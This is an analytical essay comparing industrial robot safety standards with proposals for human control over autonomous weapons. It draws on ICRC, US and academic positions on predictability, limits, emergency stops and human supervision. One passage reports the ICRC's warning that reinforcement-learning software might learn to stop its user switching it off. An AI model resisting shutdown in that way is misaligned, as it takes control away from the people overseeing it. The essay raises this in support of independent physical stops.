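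In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini propose rules based on this reasoning. They are Italian academics and members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of researchers that supports a treaty on autonomous weapons. They reject any single formula for human control and would make the level required depend on the weapon's mission, where it is used and how it works. A weapon that searches a town for targets would need more human control than one that shoots down rockets over a base. A robot integrator's risk assessment likewise starts from the task, the place and the people nearby.

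The United States opposes binding rules but accepts part of this. It warned in *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a working paper for the CCW's expert group, that a weapon might cause unanticipated problems if armed forces used it in ways its developers and testers had not considered.

### Limits that don't depend on the software

A force limit protects a worker even if the program moving the arm is badly written or too complicated for anyone to understand, because the robot can't push harder than the limit as long as the safety function works. In the ICRC's terms, the limit makes the outcome more predictable without anyone having to understand the process.

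Limits on where and how long a weapon can operate work partly like force limits on a robot. If a loitering weapon can't leave a ten-kilometre square and shuts down after ten minutes, its user knows roughly where and when it could strike, even if nobody can explain how it picks a target. But the user still doesn't know what it will hit inside the square or how many people will be nearby. Unlike a force limit, these limits restrict the opportunities for injury without capping the injury itself.

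Using a smaller warhead comes closer to limiting a robot's force. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, lists payload among the factors that determine how hazardous an autonomous weapon is, and notes that cluster munitions are more dangerous than munitions with a smaller blast radius. Payload matters for robots too, because a heavier load lowers the permitted speed.

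Limits on the type of target are weaker because they depend on recognition. The circuit that stops a robot arm only has to detect that something has crossed the beam, whatever task the arm is doing. A weapon restricted to tanks has to tell a tank from a bus, so the same software may both choose the target and enforce the restriction, in which case one mistake defeats both. The ICRC gives the example of an image classifier trained on pictures of cats on chairs, which might then label any picture of a chair as a cat. Limits on time and area avoid this problem, so they are closer to the robot safeguards.

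### Accidental and intended harm

The most obvious objection to the comparison is that weapons are supposed to cause harm, and one that couldn't damage anything would be useless. A robot never needs to hurt anyone to do its job, so an engineer can keep lowering its speed until a collision is harmless, although this loses some production.

The robot limits also protect everyone in the cell equally. ISO/TS 15066 sets one force limit for the chest, which doesn't rise when production is urgent. In war, soldiers may lawfully attack enemy fighters, though not those who are wounded or surrendering, and some harm to civilians may also be lawful. Blanchard and colleagues cite these different risk thresholds for combatants and noncombatants as a reason civilian frameworks for AI risk can't simply be carried over to armed conflict.

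The comparison can still hold despite this objection if it covers only unintended harm. Civilians near a target are then in a similar position to workers near a robot, because both are close to a dangerous machine whose task is not directed at them. The ICRC used the comparison in roughly this way.

That leaves out the people the weapon is meant to attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that a moral agent must take any decision affecting a person's life, including a combatant's, because a machine isn't human and can't recognise a person's humanity as another human can. A perfectly reliable and predictable weapon could still fail this test. Robot safety standards offer no guidance here because they don't allow a robot to injure anyone deliberately.

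### When stopping is safe

Stopping is usually the safest thing a robot can do. When the experimental controller that Parma and colleagues built can't find a safe movement, it brakes as hard as the motors allow. But switching off a missile launcher doesn't help if the missile is already in flight and can't be recalled, and the same is true of a gun and its shells. Switching off an air defence system during an attack may get the people it protects killed.

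This also affects how sensitive the safeguards can be. A light curtain can stop the robot for a person, a dropped glove or a stray box, because a false alarm loses only a little production. With an air defence system, errors in either direction are serious. It may shoot down a friendly aircraft if it fires too readily, or let a missile through if it doesn't fire readily enough. The ICRC describes the same dilemma in self-driving cars. Some have braked for hazards that weren't there, and in 2018 one killed a pedestrian after failing to brake.

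Still, a robot is safe to stop partly because engineers made it so, for example by fitting brakes that hold the arm when the power fails. Weapon designers can take some similar steps. The United States recommends considering mechanisms that make a weapon destroy or deactivate itself, as some mines do. It gives the example of defensive rounds that self-destruct in flight to reduce the damage if they miss.

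Designers can also make a weapon's emergency stop independent of its software, as it is on an industrial robot. The ICRC warns that software trained by reinforcement learning may learn to prevent its user from switching it off. A stop that physically cuts the power doesn't depend on the software. It would still have to act before the weapon fired, and it wouldn't resolve the dilemma of an air defence crew under attack.

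### People who wander in and enemies who interfere

A factory decides who may enter a robot cell and trains the people who do. Armies rarely have that much control over a battlefield. Civilians flee, come back for their belongings or never leave, and fighters may hide among them.

Armed forces can sometimes get closer to factory conditions by choosing where to fight. Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, describes two ways in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*: using autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out while the weapon operates. The United States suggests warning civilian air traffic. The gate in a robot's fence does more than warn people, because it stops the machine if they enter anyway. Clearing an area for a weapon may also mean removing people from their homes, whereas a robot's fence takes up floor space belonging to the company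 that wanted the robot.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to approve attacks on people even in empty surroundings, such as the high seas or a desert, because a fighter there may be wounded or trying to surrender. A weapon would have to detect that such a fighter is no longer a lawful target, while a fence has to detect only that someone is present.

Autonomous weapons are harder to safeguard than industrial robots because an enemy would try to fool their sensors and could also exploit their safeguards. Factory workers sometimes bypass a guard to save time, but they aren't trying to make the robot hit a colleague. A robot is meant to stop when anyone steps through its light curtain, but if a weapon held its fire whenever it detected a civilian vehicle, enemy soldiers would have a good reason to drive one.

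Having a person check the target may help, but the ICRC notes that altered images can sometimes fool people too. Simple physical limits are harder to get around. If a weapon has little fuel and a short range, an enemy who tricks its sensors can misdirect it only within that range. Possible enemy interference is therefore a serious objection to relying on a weapon's sensors, but it makes limits on range and duration more useful.

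### Measuring whether a weapon passes

An integrator can measure the force of a robot's collision and compare it with a numerical limit, but there is no agreed number for how predictable a weapon must be. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, announced a study of this problem, Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked*, in *Mystery Machines* (2020). The institute said it was still unclear what "predictable" meant for an intelligent system, or how anyone could measure and enforce a suitable threshold.

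Blanchard and colleagues raise the same difficulty about the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons. Predictability is a matter of degree, running from simple mechanical systems to ones so erratic that no army would want them. Real weapons fall in between, so a ban needs a cut-off point.

They also argue that predictability shouldn't be judged by itself. A highly unpredictable weapon, or part of one, might be acceptable if it could do almost no damage, and an entirely predictable weapon might still do terrible damage. They propose assessing overall risk instead, which combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Their assessment covers the weapon's own hazards, the people and things within reach, how vulnerable these are, and measures that reduce the danger, such as geographical boundaries and time limits.

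This is closer to how robot integrators work, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Blanchard and colleagues would leave that decision to a forum of many interested groups, though they admit it is hard to say who belongs to the relevant community when the rules are international. Employers, unions and regulators can argue over a robot standard in a committee, but the civilians most exposed to a weapon may live in a country that has no say over the weapon's design.

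The safety figures for robots aren't settled either, so the gap between robots and weapons is smaller than it looks. Researchers still dispute the force limit for the chest, but integrators have had a usable rule in the meantime. States could similarly set maximum areas and durations for particular uses of weapons without first agreeing on a general measure of predictability. These limits would be partly arbitrary, but testers could check whether a weapon shut down on time.

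Checking that armies respect the limits would be harder. A safety inspector can visit a factory with a force gauge, but few armies would let a rival examine their targeting software. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Filling the Empty Box* suggests that states could be required to tell one another which weapons they exempt from the normal level of human control, and why. Other states would then know what had been promised, but they couldn't tell from these disclosures whether the software still complied after an update.

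### What the person does in a robot cell

The ICRC calls human supervision an absolute minimum for autonomous weapons. But in a robot cell, automatic safeguards do most of the monitoring, and the person is mainly someone to protect.

The formula for speed and separation monitoring shows why engineers prefer sensors to supervisors. With the values that Parma and colleagues used, the robot must have stopped by the time the person is 0.49 m away. If a supervisor had to notice the person and press a button, and this took one second instead of 0.15 seconds with the other values unchanged, the person would walk 1.6 m in that time instead of 0.24 m.

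| | Automatic system (0.15 s) | Human supervisor (1 s, assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at which the robot must already have stopped | 0.49 m | 1.85 m |
| Distance needed for the robot to move at 1.02 m/s | 1.5 m | 3.7 m |

The robot would have to stand still whenever anyone came within 1.85 m, which would make it useless for most shared work. Somebody who has been watching an uneventful process for hours would probably also take longer than one second to react. Weapons leave even less time. An object flying at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers 45 m in 0.15 seconds and 300 m in one second.

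Supervisors are also much less dependable than ISO expects a safety function to be. Performance level d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours, so a supervisor who matched that level would miss, on average, fewer than one emergency in twelve careers.

ISO standards do sometimes rely on people, for example when a programmer stands beside a moving robot. The robot stops if the programmer lets go of an enabling switch, so a distracted or unconscious programmer is reasonably safe. Under human-on-the-loop supervision, however, a weapon attacks unless the operator steps in. A weapon that needs approval before each attack is closer to the enabling switch, because it does not fire if the operator is asleep.

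The robot standard therefore supports building limits into the design much more than it supports human supervision. Its provisions that make a person part of the normal control of a moving robot are a better argument for requiring human approval than for giving a human a veto.

### The human as a fail-safe

Amoroso and Tamburrini want people to do the job that robot engineers mostly give to sensors. In their account, human control must be a fail-safe that keeps a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians or causing them excessive harm. It must also ensure that someone can be held responsible for an unlawful attack and that a moral agent makes the decisions about people's lives. They adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey to set out how much control different uses would need.

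| Division of work | When Amoroso and Tamburrini might accept it |
|---|---|
| A person selects the target and starts the attack | Normal rule |
| Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Normal rule |
| Software selects a target and a person must approve | Planned attacks on known targets; places where a person confirms there are no civilians |
| Software selects and attacks, but a person can veto | Defence of occupied sites and vehicles |
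| Software selects and attacks without further human involvement | Never |

The veto is the least convincing of these as a fail-safe. They would allow it for systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts incoming rockets, but concede in a footnote that sudden attacks may require a response faster than any human reaction. For such cases they suggest a special regime, in which the display might, for instance, colour incoming objects by how closely they resemble known projectiles. This could help an operator notice a change, but it wouldn't give them more time to act.

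Defina suggests that designers may need to make autonomous weapons work at human speed. Cobots already do something like this when they slow down as a person approaches. An army could apply the idea to a loitering weapon, which can circle while an operator looks at the target, but not to defending against an incoming missile, because the enemy determines how fast the missile arrives.

Human control may still be worth having where the person is a poor fail-safe. Amoroso and Tamburrini's other two reasons for it, responsibility and moral agency, apply even when the person can't react quickly, but only if that person has made a real decision. An operator with half a second to veto an attack has hardly made one. For fast defensive weapons, the real decision comes earlier, when a commander chooses where and when to switch on the autonomous mode. Defina, however, maintains that earlier human input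 can't replace control during a specific attack.

### The American case for autonomy

The United States argues that autonomy can help armed forces obey the law of war. It reasoned in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) that weapons that do what commanders intend help them fight lawfully and minimise harm to civilians. Its 2019 paper applies this argument to three uses of autonomy.

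An operator may pick out an enemy air defence system and fire a missile that recognises the target's radar signals and steers itself there. The US sees no new legal problem in this, because the operator chose the target and the software only improves the aim. Software can also help people decide what to attack, as when a radar works out where incoming shells came from. Whether people should rely on it depends on how often it mistakes civilian objects for military ones, whether other information supports it, and how urgent the decision is.

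The hardest case is a weapon that attacks something its commander didn't know about when they switched it on, such as a system that protects a vehicle from incoming rockets. The ICRC considers this uncertainty the central problem with autonomous weapons. The US replies that a commander can still act lawfully if the system reliably hits only military targets, the expected harm to civilians isn't excessive, and the commander takes feasible precautions. The legal duties bind people rather than machines, so the weapon doesn't have to make the legal judgment.

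The US compares a future autonomous weapon with a minefield or an artillery barrage, either of which could stop enemy forces from entering an area. If the new weapon were better at distinguishing enemy forces from everyone else, using it might count as a precaution the commander should take. In a later submission to the UN, the US maintained that existing law already provides the framework for these weapons.

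### Assessing "at least as stringent"

The ICRC's claim that standards for weapons should be "at least as stringent" as civilian ones is a good argument for constraints. If a factory has to limit where a welding robot can reach, it would be odd for an army to put no limits on where a weapon can attack. The robot standard also supports requiring an independent way to stop the machine and setting strict requirements for the parts that people's safety depends on.

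The comparison gives less support to the rest of the ICRC's position. ISO lets a robot work all night in an empty factory once the integrator has dealt with the risks. A government that favours autonomous weapons could cite this as a precedent, arguing that it had tested the weapon, restricted its area and kept civilians away, so constant supervision was no more necessary than for a robot behind a fence.

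The ICRC could answer that "at least" sets a minimum, so matching the civilian standard might not be enough. It could also hold the government to the rest of that standard, under which the robot may run unsupervised because a fence keeps people out, a dependable safeguard stops the arm if someone gets in, and the integrator has validated that particular installation. A ship defending itself on the open sea might come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but a weapon searching for vehicles to attack near a town would not.

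The claim also assumes that civilian standards work. The ICRC report describes how strict the robot rules are but gives no injury rates for industrial robots, so it doesn't show how many accidents the rules prevent. The rules are also a weak precedent for acting early. The ICRC wants states to limit autonomous weapons before they spread, but it acknowledges that civilian standards often come after the technology they govern.

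The ICRC and the US disagree largely because the ICRC compares an autonomous weapon with a civilian machine, while the US compares it with the weapon it might replace. An autonomous weapon could be far more discriminating than a minefield and still fall well short of what ISO expects of a factory robot. If a commander is certain to use either the autonomous weapon or mines, the American comparison is more useful for the civilians nearby. But if a weapon seems precise, commanders may be tempted to attack in places where they would never have laid mines, exposing civilians there to a risk they would not otherwise have faced.
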